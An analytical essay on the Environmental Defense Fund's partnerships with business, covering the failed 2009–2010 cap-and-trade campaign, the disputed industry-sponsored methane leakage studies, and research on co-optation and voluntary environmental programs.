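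EDF needed an agreement more than any other partner in USCAP did, which put it in a weaker position than in its earlier negotiations. It could have walked away from McDonald's without losing much, and in 1989 the White House needed EDF's endorsement more than EDF needed that particular bill.

### The end in the Senate

Opposition grew quickly after the House vote. Members of the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, confronted Democrats at public meetings that summer. In January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, won the Massachusetts Senate seat of the late Edward Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' 60-vote majority. In April an explosion on a BP oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico made it harder to offer oil-state senators concessions in exchange for their votes. In July Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up on the bill without holding a vote.

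Accounts differ on how close the bill came to passing the Senate. emLab says Democrats were "short just a handful of votes." Skocpol writes that no version could have come close to 60 votes, and that no Republican senator would have supported one. A better economy or a few more concessions might have been enough if the shortfall was small, but if Skocpol is right, USCAP needed a different strategy or a different Senate.

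### A bargain without a public

Skocpol's own explanation is that USCAP negotiated a deal among insiders that had no organized public support. She compares USCAP's campaign with the one for health care reform, which Congress passed in March 2010, during the same recession and under the same president.

The climate and health reform campaigns both accepted compromises with business. But health reformers also built Health Care for America Now, a network of unions and community groups that could pressure legislators in their home districts. It campaigned for a government-run insurance plan, then dropped this demand and kept pressing for a weaker bill when the alternative was no bill. Skocpol thinks this helped stop Democrats from abandoning reform after Brown's victory.

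Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone had $80 million to $100 million a year, while the health network raised about $47 million in total. But climate groups spent much of their money on television advertisements that promised green jobs in general terms and did not explain how the bill would help a particular family. A separate campaign with about 200 field organizers began only after the House had voted. In May 2009, just 24% of respondents to a national poll said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

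When USCAP launched, Environmental Defense Fund's *Leading Companies Call For Bold Action on Global Warming* also cited polls in which majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported such a plan. People can express that kind of support without giving anything up, and senators had little reason to fear losing it.

The comparison with health care is useful but imperfect. Health reform had been a Democratic goal for decades and passed the Senate with no Republican votes. Climate policy divided Democrats by region, and 44 of them voted against Waxman-Markey. A network of activists might have pushed reluctant Democrats in Ohio or West Virginia, but voters in those states had more to lose from higher coal prices than from wider insurance coverage. Skocpol acknowledges these regional divisions. Her argument is stronger as an explanation of why USCAP had no alternative when its strategy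 failed than as evidence that a popular movement would have won in 2010.

### Other explanations for the defeat

EDF's account of the campaign is better documented than its account of the defeat. The journalist Eric Pooley, who later became a senior vice president at EDF, interviewed USCAP's leaders for his book *The Climate War*. He finished it before the Senate gave up, so it records what the leaders hoped to achieve but not how EDF later explained the failure.

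Environmentalists in Washington gave Skocpol explanations for the climate bill's failure, though she does not identify them as EDF's official view. Some said the recession had made a climate law impossible. More blamed President Obama for putting health care first or failing to lead. She points out that these explanations conflict, because if the recession had ruled out success, leadership could not have rescued the bill. Obama had also helped find the last votes in the House. When climate groups asked for more, his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them to "get me some Republicans."

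Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* attributes more of the outcome to luck, arguing that without the filibuster, or with a recession at some other time, the bill would have passed and people would now be praising USCAP's strategy. This is a fair warning against treating every defeat as proof of a bad plan. But USCAP's leaders knew about the filibuster from the start, and they planned to overcome it by having companies win Republican votes.

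Supporters of a carbon tax blamed the design of the bill. Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) argues that its backers hid the price that would make people use less carbon. Opponents could then name their own price, and they told families the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year. Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins had instead proposed auctioning allowances and returning money to households, an approach Skocpol favors. This would have given ordinary people a visible reason to support the law, but left less to offer the companies in USCAP.

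The activist Bill McKibben doubted that the bill was worth so much effort. In Grist's *Beyond baby steps analyzing the cap and trade flop*, he argued that a partial health reform still helps people, while a small carbon price adopted this late would do too little about warming. He is right that passing a bill is only a means, but a later Congress can tighten a weak cap once it is law.

### How much lobbying mattered

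Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying over Waxman-Markey, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC). In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to estimate how this lobbying affected the bill's chances.

Meng and Rode first had to work out which companies stood to gain or lose from the bill, and they did not want to rely on what the companies said. People could bet on the bill in a prediction market, where the price of a bet reflects the estimated chance of an event. Meng and Rode compared changes in this price with changes in companies' stock prices. If a company's stock tends to fall by 0.5% when the chance of a climate law rises by five percentage points, investors seem to think the law would cut the company's value by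 about 10%.

Meng and Rode then matched these expected gains and losses with lobbying records. Companies with more at stake spent more, whichever side they were on. The expected winners spent more in total, but lobbying by the expected losers was more effective. Using a model of how the two sides respond to each other, Meng and Rode estimated that all the lobbying together cut the bill's chances from 55% to 42%. They put the expected cost to society at $60 billion, which implies that the law would have been worth about $460 billion.

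The 13-point estimate is rough because it depends on the model and on investors having judged the bill correctly. Lobbying also explains only part of the bill's risk of failure, which would have been 45% even without lobbying.

Meng and Rode's results are partly favorable to USCAP. Gabbatiss (2019) reports in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* that General Electric and the utility PG&E, both founding members of USCAP, were among the biggest lobbying spenders that stood to gain. Their support was therefore probably sincere, or at least in their financial interest. But recruiting likely winners did not overcome opposition from the companies that stood to lose. emLab's summary of the research suggests that Congress could improve a future bill's chances by choosing more carefully which companies get free permits. A coalition like USCAP is poorly placed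 to do this, because its members negotiate for themselves and the most effective opponents may not be members.

### What had changed since 1990

USCAP copied the market design of the acid rain program but lacked the political conditions that had helped that program pass. Most importantly, in 1990 a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, had promised to act and his own staff wrote the bill, which gave Republicans in Congress a reason to support it. In 2009 USCAP expected companies to win Republican support as Bush had, but there was little evidence that they could.

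The parties had also moved apart. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress on their environmental votes, and Skocpol calculates that the gap between the average Democratic and Republican scores grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Much of this happened by 2000, well before the recession or the Tea Party, so USCAP's founders could have seen it. They may have given too much weight to a few friendly Republicans such as John McCain, who had sponsored earlier climate bills but did not support one in 2010.

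Carbon dioxide was also harder to cut than sulfur dioxide. Power plants had no substitute that could cut it as cheaply, and on the same scale, as western coal had cut sulfur dioxide. USCAP expected that until 2025, carbon prices would be too low to cover the full cost of capturing carbon at coal plants.

The acid rain program also covered one pollutant from one industry, while Waxman-Markey covered most of the economy. In 1990 Congress could win votes by moving allowances between utilities. In 2009 coal, oil, gas and manufacturing all competed for allowances, and concessions that won over coal-state legislators helped drive BP and ConocoPhillips out of the coalition.

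## Methane research carried out with gas companies

In 2011, the year after the climate bill failed in the Senate, EDF launched a research project with the natural gas industry to find out how much methane was escaping from American wells, pipelines and storage sites. Measuring up close is the surest way to learn which valve or tank is leaking, but Energy Innovation notes that researchers need permission from gas companies and landowners to do so. A company can influence the results just by deciding whom to let in and where, a problem that outside evaluators of AI models also face.

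### How much leakage cancels the advantage over coal

Natural gas is mostly methane. A power plant that burns it emits about half as much carbon dioxide as a coal plant, but methane that escapes unburned is a far stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. Inside Climate News' *Landmark Paper Underestimated Methane Leaks from Gas Production, Study Says* puts its warming effect at 86 times that of carbon dioxide over 20 years and 34 times over 100 years. The 100-year figure is lower because methane does not stay in the atmosphere as long.

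Burning a ton of methane produces 2.75 tons of carbon dioxide. A coal plant would emit about 5.5 tons to generate the same electricity. If 1% of the methane leaks before it reaches the power plant, about 0.01 tons escape for every ton burned. Over 20 years, that warms the climate as much as another 0.9 tons of carbon dioxide, so the total for gas is about 3.6 tons:

| Share of methane leaked | Gas, over 20 years | Gas, over 100 years | Coal |
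|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 tons | 3.1 tons | 5.5 tons |
| 2.3% | 4.8 tons | 3.6 tons | 5.5 tons |
| 4% | 6.3 tons | 4.2 tons | 5.5 tons |

On these figures, gas loses its climate advantage over coal when about 3.1% of it leaks, measured over 20 years, or about 7.5% measured over 100 years. The calculation is rough and leaves out methane that escapes from coal mines.

Nobody knew which row of the table was right. Howarth (2014) argued that over 20 years gas was worse for the climate than coal or oil, whatever people used it for. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he and his colleagues had earlier estimated, from sparse data, that as much as 4.3% of gas leaked at well sites and another 1.4% to 3.6% leaked from pipelines and other equipment. EPA's estimate for well sites was 0.47%.

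EPA calculated its figure by multiplying the number of wells in the country by the average number of devices at each well and an average emission rate for each type of device. Some of these averages came from a 1996 study by EPA and a gas industry research institute, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Use Allegedly Flawed Studies to Estimate Methane Emissions* (2018).

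### The University of Texas study

EDF planned 16 studies of methane emissions, covering every stage from the well to the customer. It announced the first in September 2013, in *First academic study released in EDF's groundbreaking methane emissions series*. David Allen, a chemical engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, led that study.

Nine gas companies, including Chevron, Shell and a subsidiary of ExxonMobil, sponsored the study along with EDF. The companies provided 90% of its $2.3 million budget, according to the Texas Tribune (2013), and let Allen's team onto their sites. Foundations and individual donors, including the Walton Family Foundation, paid for EDF's own part in the research.

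Allen, Torres and colleagues measured emissions at 190 sites for *Measurements of methane emissions at natural gas production sites* (2013). At 150 sites, they measured wells in routine production, and at another 27 they measured completions, in which a crew clears liquid out of a newly fractured well so that gas can flow. The completions released an average of 1.7 metric tons of methane, compared with the 81 tons assumed in EPA's inventory. Emissions from leaking equipment and from pneumatic devices, which use gas pressure to operate valves and pumps, equaled or exceeded EPA's estimates.

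The team calculated national emissions of 957,000 metric tons a year for the types of source it had measured, compared with about 1.2 million in EPA's inventory. It then added EPA's figures for all other sources, which brought the total to 2.3 million tons, or 0.42% of gas production. Almost 60% of this total came from the inventory, which later research found to be much too low.

The sponsors had reason to be pleased with 0.42%. But the study also found that ordinary equipment was leaking at least as much as EPA thought, which was less welcome to them. EDF emphasized these leaks and cited the low figure for completions as evidence that EPA's regulations worked.

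### Who chose the wells

Critics attacked the study within minutes of its release. The director of Food and Water Watch, an advocacy group, called it "more spin than science." The researchers replied that they could not have reached the wells without the companies' participation, and that the industry had no say in how they interpreted the data.

About three weeks later, the authors corrected their conflict-of-interest statement, according to the Shale Gas Information Platform. The statement published with the paper lists Allen's consulting for ExxonMobil in 2012, another author's consulting for Shell and a third author's joint appointment at a private firm. Disclosing these ties at the start would have been easy and would have spared the authors some suspicion.

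A more serious objection concerned the choice of sites. Anthony Ingraffea, an engineer at Cornell who had worked with Howarth on the higher estimate, told Climate Central that companies would take researchers to the wells with the best technology. Allen's university confirmed that his team had chosen from sites the companies made available and had told the companies roughly when it would arrive.

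The team tried to limit the problem by recruiting many companies, covering several regions and setting a minimum number of sites in each. In an account published by the University of Texas, the team acknowledged that the companies were volunteers and that "representativeness cannot be assured." The nine companies owned almost 12% of American gas wells but produced 16% of the gas, so their average well was about a third more productive than the national average.

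Years later, EDF researchers studied the least productive sites, which make up 80% of American oil and gas production sites but supply only 6% of the output. *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* (Omara, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2022) estimated that these sites released about half of the methane from all well sites and lost more than 10% of the gas they produced. A sample drawn from mid-size and large companies could easily have included too few low-production sites, even if every company had chosen its sites honestly.

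A defender of the study argued in Scientific American's *On environmentalism and 'frackademia'* that the fuss over industry influence was distracting people from useful data. This is fair for the measurements themselves, since a completion that releases 1.7 tons is good evidence of what the equipment can do, regardless of who invited the researchers. But it is much weaker evidence of emissions at wells whose owners did not invite them.

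### The dispute over the sampler

The study had another possible flaw, unrelated to who chose the wells. Allen's team made many of its measurements with a Hi-Flow Sampler, a portable device that sucks in a leak along with the surrounding air. One sensor measures the gas when it makes up less than about 5% of the mixture, and a second is supposed to take over above that level. If the second sensor does not start, the device records a large leak as a small one.

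Touché Howard, the engineer who invented the technology behind the sampler, suspected that this had happened. The failure seemed to occur mainly when the gas contained a lot of hydrocarbons other than methane. Howard (2015), in *University of Texas study underestimates national methane emissions*, reported that at sites where methane made up less than 91% of the gas, only 4 of 259 measurements (1.5%) were high enough to need the second sensor, compared with 68 of 510 (13.3%) at sites with purer methane. The difference persisted when he left out the Rocky Mountain region, where Colorado's strict regulations might have explained part of it.

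Howard also tested the team's own sampler in March 2014, with the team's cooperation. After about 20 minutes it began to show gas concentrations 11 to 57 times too low. The fault disappeared once the team recalibrated the sampler.

As a further check, the team had also measured emissions from downwind at 19 sites. The researchers released a tracer gas at a known rate and compared its concentration downwind with that of methane. If the methane was twice as concentrated as the tracer, the site was releasing methane at twice the tracer's rate. Howard found that the downwind and on-site totals for all 19 sites were close only because errors in opposite directions had canceled out. At nine sites with less pure gas, where the sampler had supplied at least a fifth of the on-site figure, the on-site figure was only half the downwind figure. He concluded that the sampler's readings at such sites were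 too low by a factor of three to five.

Allen and his co-authors replied that they had tested the device in the laboratory and the field and checked it against other data. According to Environmental Defense Fund, they said the fault "did not significantly impact" their results. Howard answered that the laboratory tests proved little because the team had calibrated the sampler just beforehand. He had also hoped to examine the unpublished raw data. He told Inside Climate News that he signed a nondisclosure agreement at the university's request but the university never signed it. Allen disputed that the university had been unwilling.

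EDF staff and academic colleagues then estimated the fault's largest possible effect. EDF's *Our Interpretation of the UT Study Still Holds. Here’s Why* reported that the study might have understated emissions from the sources it examined by 12% to 24%, and those from the whole production stage by less than 7% to 14%. EDF was defending research it had organized, but publishing a worst case was a reasonable way to do it.

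The environmental group NC Warn and 130 other organizations accused Allen of knowingly using flawed data. The EPA's inspector general declined to investigate him, according to SEJ's *EPA Watchdog Declines To Investigate Chemistry Professor*. In a separate review, the inspector general's office concluded in 2018 that some samplers had failed but nobody had established how often. Howard probably found a real error in the study, though its size is still uncertain.

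### A certificate for shale gas

In the same year as the Texas study, EDF helped found the Center for Sustainable Shale Development in Pittsburgh, with gas companies such as Chevron and Shell, several foundations and other environmental groups. The center wrote voluntary standards for protecting air and water in the Appalachian shale fields, and companies that passed an independent audit could advertise that they were certified. Opponents of fracking, the high-pressure fracturing of rock to release gas, objected that EDF was endorsing the practice and that a center for extracting fossil fuel should not have "sustainable" in its name.

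The objection has some force because certification is voluntary. A measurement can embarrass the company that allowed it, but a company that expects to fail an audit can choose not to apply, so the public sees certificates but few failures. A certificate for a careful driller may also improve the reputation of shale gas from drillers who never applied. EDF could answer that drilling was expanding anyway and that the standards would lead some companies to drill more cleanly. That would justify the standards without requiring EDF to lend its name to the industry's preferred description of itself.

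### Measurement without an invitation

Five years after the Texas study, *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) combined the intervening research into a new national estimate. EDF scientists led the work with colleagues from 15 other institutions. They estimated 2015 emissions at 13 million metric tons, or 2.3% of gas production, which was 63% above EPA's inventory.

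The 2.3% covers the whole supply chain and includes oil sites, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.42%. Production alone accounted for 7.6 million tons, or about 1.3% of gas production. It is fairer to compare each study's production total with EPA's inventory of the time. Allen's was about a tenth below the inventory, while the new total was more than double the inventory's 3.5 million tons.

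The new estimate relied mainly on downwind measurements of whole sites, which researchers can often make from a public road. The operators had little or no warning of these measurements. Alvarez and colleagues then checked the results against aircraft measurements over nine regions that produced about 30% of the country's gas. The two methods agreed within their margins of error.

The researchers gave two reasons for avoiding measurement by invitation. Companies with cleaner sites are probably more willing to let researchers in, and workers are likely to be more careful, or to fix a leak, when they know a measurement team is coming. The researchers could not tell how large this bias was. An industry group objected to the change, complaining that researchers had collected the data without companies' collaboration. Environmental Defense Fund (2018) replied that this did not affect whether others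 could verify the estimates, and that it prevented the bias that advance notice might cause.

The newer downwind studies also measured something different from Allen's team, so their results don't simply show that the companies had been hiding leaks. Allen's team added up emissions from individual devices, while the downwind method captures everything a site releases, including gas from a tank hatch left open or a stuck valve. These failures are rare but release a lot of gas. In an infrared survey of about 8,000 sites by helicopter, only about 4% had a visible plume, and 90% of the plumes came from tanks. Such large leaks can be too dangerous to measure up close, even with the owner's permission.

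Alvarez and colleagues think these failures explain most of the gap. They recalculated the inventory for the production stage using newer measurements of individual devices, and the result was still within about 10% of EPA's figure. In *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017) had found a similar gap in one Texas gas field, where adding up emissions from the components gave only two-thirds of the emissions measured from outside the sites. So measuring only the devices would probably have produced too low a figure even with a random sample of wells.

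The two explanations are connected in practice, because researchers need an operator's permission to measure individual devices on its site. These measurements are still useful, since a plume seen from the road does not show which part needs repair. But a national total based only on invited visits is likely to miss both the worst operators and the worst leaks.

Allen co-authored the 2017 and 2018 papers, which is some evidence that the method had misled him in 2013 and that he had not set out to please the industry. It also shows that research begun with companies' cooperation can lead to findings they dislike, provided the researchers have another way to collect data. The funders listed in the 2018 paper were foundations and federal agencies, not gas companies.

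The higher figure greatly weakened the case for gas. In the simple calculation above, leakage of 2.3% reduces its advantage over coal from about half to 13% over 20 years. Alvarez and colleagues estimated that over 20 years the leaks caused roughly as much warming as burning the gas did, which would eliminate almost all of that advantage. Ingraffea said in a statement published by Earthworks that the study confirmed there was "no 'bridge fuel.'" EDF drew the milder conclusion that companies should find and fix the leaks, which wasted about $2 billion of gas a year.

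### Federal rules and MethaneSAT

In 2016, before the national synthesis appeared, EPA issued its first rules specifically limiting methane from new oil and gas sites. The agency consulted the Texas study, EDF's best-known early study, but the EPA Office of Inspector General found that it used none of the study's data in the final standards or in its inventory. The study's low 2013 estimate therefore did not directly weaken the rules, and EDF cannot claim that the study supplied the numbers behind them.

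The rules then changed with the party in power. The first Trump administration removed the methane limits in 2020, and Congress restored them in 2021. In December 2023 EPA adopted stricter standards that also covered existing sites. The standards let approved outside groups report very large leaks they detected by satellite or aircraft, and required operators to investigate those reports. This program would have given some legal force to measurements made without a company's consent. In 2025 EPA postponed several deadlines, including the program's.

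Meanwhile, EDF built its own satellite. Aerial surveys had already found leaks several times larger than those in official inventories, according to *Technological Maturity of Aircraft-Based Methane Sensing for Greenhouse Gas Mitigation*, but an airplane can cover only a limited area and needs permission to fly in many countries. MethaneSAT, which an EDF subsidiary launched in March 2024, could measure emissions across entire oil and gas regions around the world without EDF having to ask the companies there. Its operators lost contact with it in June 2025, about 15 months after launch, and found that it had lost power.

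## The charge of co-optation and the evidence on it

People who say that business has co-opted EDF usually have more than one complaint. Some think EDF softens its demands to stay on good terms with a company, or lends its name to weak measures. Others object to where its money comes from. Grassroots groups complain that it takes credit and influence that belong to them, and some critics think its partnerships weaken the case for new laws. Any of these complaints could be true without the others, and they call for different evidence. EDF's accounts can show who funds it, for example, but not whether Congress would have passed a stricter law without it.

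### What counts as co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the best-known account of co-optation in a 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programs in the South. Powerful local interests could have obstructed the TVA, so it gave some of them a part in its work. Selznick defined co-optation as bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to it. The outsiders sometimes get only the appearance of power, such as a seat on a committee that decides nothing, but they can also get real power and change the organization. Selznick thought this had happened at the TVA, where established farm interests steered the agency's agricultural programs toward their own goals.

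Co-optation in this sense can backfire on the organization that attempts it. McDonald's probably hoped to calm its critics when it agreed to a joint task force with EDF, but EDF used its position to help persuade the company to stop using the foam box.

Another sociologist, William Gamson, separated being let in from getting results. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American groups that had challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of its cause, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. The answers give four possible outcomes:

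| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | Full response | Co-optation |
| Opponents did not accept the group | Preemption | Collapse |

EDF got a full response from McDonald's, with both a place on the task force and a new sandwich wrap. The Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste (CCHW) got rid of the box but had no lasting role in the talks, which is closer to preemption. The climate coalition looks most like co-optation, since EDF spent years negotiating with chief executives and Congress passed no law. But a group can lose a Senate vote without having been co-opted. Gamson's categories describe how a challenge ended, and explaining why takes further evidence.

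### The critics and EDF's replies

The journalist Mark Dowie argued in his 1995 book *Losing Ground* that the large national environmental groups had traded much of their movement's force for polite access to Washington and business. Naomi Klein went further in *This Changes Everything* (2014). She sees climate change as a reason to restructure the whole economy, so she has little patience with groups that help companies make modest, profitable improvements. While promoting the book, she said that environmental groups were "more damaging" than people who deny climate change. She later softened this to say that the groups were as "deluded" as the deniers.

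Those quotations come from *Naomi Klein is Right to Worry About Climate Change, Wrong About EDF* (Pooley, 2014), one of two replies to Klein by the EDF vice president who had written the history of USCAP. Pooley pointed out that Klein accepts that the acid rain program "worked" and had told an interviewer that the right market incentives could play a huge role. In his other reply, *Naomi Klein's criticism of environmental groups misses the mark*, he wrote that EDF works with companies precisely because they are the ones polluting.

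Klein and EDF therefore disagree more about what counts as success than about particular tools. The political scientist Genevieve LeBaron explains the critics' standard in *Green NGOs cannot take big business cash and save planet*, an article in The Conversation. She argues that partnerships may reduce the harm from individual products, but that total consumption keeps rising and the partnerships help make this look acceptable. One of her examples is a WWF and Coca-Cola campaign to save polar bears, which helped sell more than a billion Coke cans with a white bear on them.

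Both sides can be right about McDonald's. The company reported that it cut restaurant waste by 30% in the 1990s, while the number of its American restaurants grew from 8,500 to 12,500. If the 30% cut applied to each restaurant, total waste rose about 3% over the decade, compared with 47% without the cut. EDF can fairly claim credit for part of that difference, while LeBaron's point that the trash did not shrink is also fair. The increase should count against EDF only if EDF could have slowed the growth of fast food.

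A partner could also add to the growth. Thomas Lyon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, warns in the magazine Resources that an environmental group's endorsement may raise a product's sales. If a cleaner process cuts the pollution from each bottle of detergent by 10% but the endorsement raises sales by 15%, total pollution rises by 3.5%.

### Whether EDF softened its demands

EDF's main evidence that it has not become lenient with its partners is its lawsuit against Duke Energy. Pooley writes that in 2007, while the two were partners in USCAP, EDF took Duke to the Supreme Court for violating the Clean Air Act and won, forcing the company to clean up some of its dirtiest plants.

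This is good evidence that EDF will fight a company while working with it. But cases take years to reach the Supreme Court, so EDF must have begun this one well before USCAP existed. Continuing a lawsuit against a new partner takes some independence, but less than starting one against an existing partner would. EDF also marched on the headquarters of another utility, American Electric Power, and rented a billboard across the street to ask how many lives the company would sacrifice to fight clean air rules. Pooley does not describe that company as a partner, however, so the protest is weaker evidence.

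EDF held firm on the acid rain cap and on McDonald's recycling plan, when it could do without an agreement, but made concessions in USCAP, when it needed one. A group should therefore worry more about co-optation when its partner would lose little by ending the partnership.

Environmental Defense Fund's *Environment-Business Partnerships Set a Green Trend* advises other advocacy groups to sign written agreements, keep their public advocacy role, stay financially independent and respect a company's sensitive business information. Confidentiality is a reasonable condition for access to a company, but it makes softened demands as hard for outsiders to detect as they were at McDonald's.

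### Walmart and the Walton family's money

EDF takes no money from the companies it works with or from their corporate foundations, according to Pooley, though it accepts gifts from individuals and private foundations. Some other groups have been less strict. LeBaron cites a report in *Time* that the Sierra Club took more than $25 million from the gas industry between 2007 and 2010. The Sierra Club also received 5% of the revenue from a line of Clorox cleaning products it endorsed, according to Resources.

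EDF's rule is harder to apply to Walmart. EDF began working with the retailer in 2005, when unions, feminists and small businesses were criticizing it, and opened an office in Walmart's hometown of Bentonville, Arkansas, two years later. Walmart does not pay EDF. But the Walton Family Foundation, established by the family of Walmart's founder, has made large grants to EDF and helped pay for EDF's part in the methane research. These grants comply with the rule because the foundation is separate from the company, but the family owns a large share of Walmart and so benefits when the company's reputation improves.

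Such a donor could influence EDF without asking it to keep quiet about Walmart. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that funders used their financial leverage to shift the attention of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from its early twentieth-century campaign against lynching and mob violence to education, a process she calls "movement capture." Education was a worthy cause, so anyone looking for corrupt or embarrassing conduct would have missed the change.

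The Walton grants do not show that the same thing happened to EDF. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the projects EDF expanded or neglected before and after the grants. A rule about whose money to accept cannot show whether it did. EDF's practice also seems less clear-cut than Pooley's statement of the rule, since member companies of an oil and gas industry body help fund some of the methane studies EDF leads.

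EDF can point to large results at Walmart. It helped persuade the chief executive to start a sustainability program and suggested that the company promote efficient light bulbs. Walmart pledged to sell 100 million of them. EDF was later a key partner in Project Gigaton, which aimed to cut a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions from Walmart's supply chain. The historian Adam Rome reports in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that Walmart met this goal in 2024, six years early.

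Rome cites no independent audit of the billion tons. Checking the figure would require emissions data from many suppliers and an estimate of what they would have emitted without the project, since some would have bought cleaner electricity or more efficient machines anyway. Walmart and EDF both have an interest in a high number, so the figure is best treated as the partners' claim until someone else has tested it.

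Only about 5% of Walmart's suppliers took part, though they account for most of its sales. Rome is more troubled that few competitors followed. Target announced a much weaker program, Costco resisted shareholders who wanted it to press its suppliers, and Amazon lagged so far behind that its employees complained. EDF chooses large partners partly in the hope that others will copy them. Rome explains the disappointing response by arguing that Costco's and Amazon's supply chains are harder to manage, so copying Walmart would put them at a disadvantage.

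### Companies that join voluntary programs

Critics of the shale center in Pittsburgh worried that gas companies would use a voluntary standard to look cleaner than they were. Researchers have tested whether this happened in other voluntary programs, using data on hundreds of companies.

The American chemical industry's trade association created a program called Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The codes set no targets for cutting pollution, each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

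King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They measured pollution using the toxic emissions that plants must report to EPA, weighting each chemical by its danger so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, which let them identify companies whose plants polluted more than similar plants.

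King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the rest of the industry began improving faster, while members improved no faster than before. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but that isn't proof that the program succeeded.

King and Lenox did not conclude that the program made members worse. When they controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method relies mainly on companies that joined or left during the study, and there were few of them. Membership grew only from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made their emissions look higher. The safest reading is that the program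 did not visibly reduce its members' emissions. It might still have helped in areas that King and Lenox did not measure, such as preventing accidents.

Electric utilities ran a similar program for greenhouse gases, the Climate Challenge, with the Department of Energy from 1995 to 2000. Each utility set its own commitment and could leave without penalty. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared 62 utilities that joined at the start, 21 that joined later and 49 that stayed out. Overall, members did not cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-members. Early joiners cut more than non-members, but late joiners did not.

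The early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states and had already invested more in pollution control. Late joiners had invested even less than the utilities that never joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that the late joiners joined partly to associate themselves with greener companies, after activists had begun to criticize utilities for staying out. Membership could therefore reflect real effort at one company and very little at another.

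The estimate for early joiners is too large to take literally. It implies that an average utility that joined early would have cut its emissions by 70% in four years, from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour to 0.204, even though the utilities in the study got more than three-quarters of their electricity from fossil fuels. The finding that early joiners did better is more credible than the size of the difference.

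Both programs lacked an independent partner who could inspect a company and criticize it publicly. King and Lenox think that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can detect and punish poor performance. They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's safety institute, which was backed by a federal regulator that could shut down a plant. They also mention advocacy groups as possible outsiders. EDF partly fits this description, since it worked in McDonald's kitchens and could denounce the company. These studies therefore give more reason to distrust a program that companies run on their own than to distrust every partnership with an environmental group.

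### Why partnerships are hard to evaluate

A more direct test of EDF's approach would compare companies that had an environmental partner with similar companies that did not. There is little research of this kind. *Evaluating NGO-Corporate Partnership Effectiveness*, a master's project by Nichols-Vinueza at Duke University, reviewed studies of voluntary environmental initiatives and reported that their effects were modest at best compared with control groups. It found very little research on which activities make a partnership work, and then relied on interviews with 27 EDF employees. They know a lot about partnerships, but interviews with them cannot show how similar companies would have done without a partner.

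Even with good data, the effect of the partnerships would be hard to isolate, because EDF and its partners choose each other. Suppose companies with partnerships cut their waste by 20% over five years and other companies cut theirs by 10%. The partnerships might explain the gap. But a company that invites environmentalists in probably has executives who already want to cut waste, or faces protesters who would have forced it to. If the companies with partnerships would have cut their waste by 18% anyway, the partnerships contributed two percentage points, not ten.

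The bias can also run the other way. A company may seek a partner because its waste is unusually hard to reduce, in which case a small improvement could be a real achievement. A fairer comparison would use companies that wanted a partner but could not get one, perhaps because EDF had no staff to spare.

Many voluntary agreements do not produce the data for a simple comparison. The European Environment Agency examined several in Europe and found signs of environmental improvement while some were in force, but monitoring and reporting were too poor for it to tell whether the agreements or existing regulations had caused the improvement. It did find evidence of other benefits, such as shared information and better environmental management, but companies can provide these more easily than a measured cut in pollution.

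### How radical groups affect moderate ones

The dispute over who deserved credit for ending McDonald's foam boxes is part of a larger question about whether moderate groups help or displace radical ones. Displacement can happen. Rome notes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that companies facing a protest campaign sometimes partner with a friendlier environmental group instead of working with the protesters. LeBaron writes that police and courts in several countries have treated street activists more harshly while politicians praise corporate partnerships, though she does not show that the praise caused the harsher treatment.

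The best-known evidence that radicals help moderates comes from the American civil rights movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines collected figures on the outside income of seven civil rights organizations from 1952 to 1970. According to Morgan (1990), who reviewed Haines's book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, the moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957, while income fell after 1965 at the two most radical groups, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality. Haines concluded that the radicals had made white donors more willing to support the moderates. He also argued that the threat of unrest helped pass laws that moderates had long wanted, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

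Morgan's main criticism is that 46% of the income figures are estimates or missing. The study also leaves out the income of the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, whose radicalism is part of Haines's explanation. And donors might have given more to moderates simply because civil rights had become a national issue.

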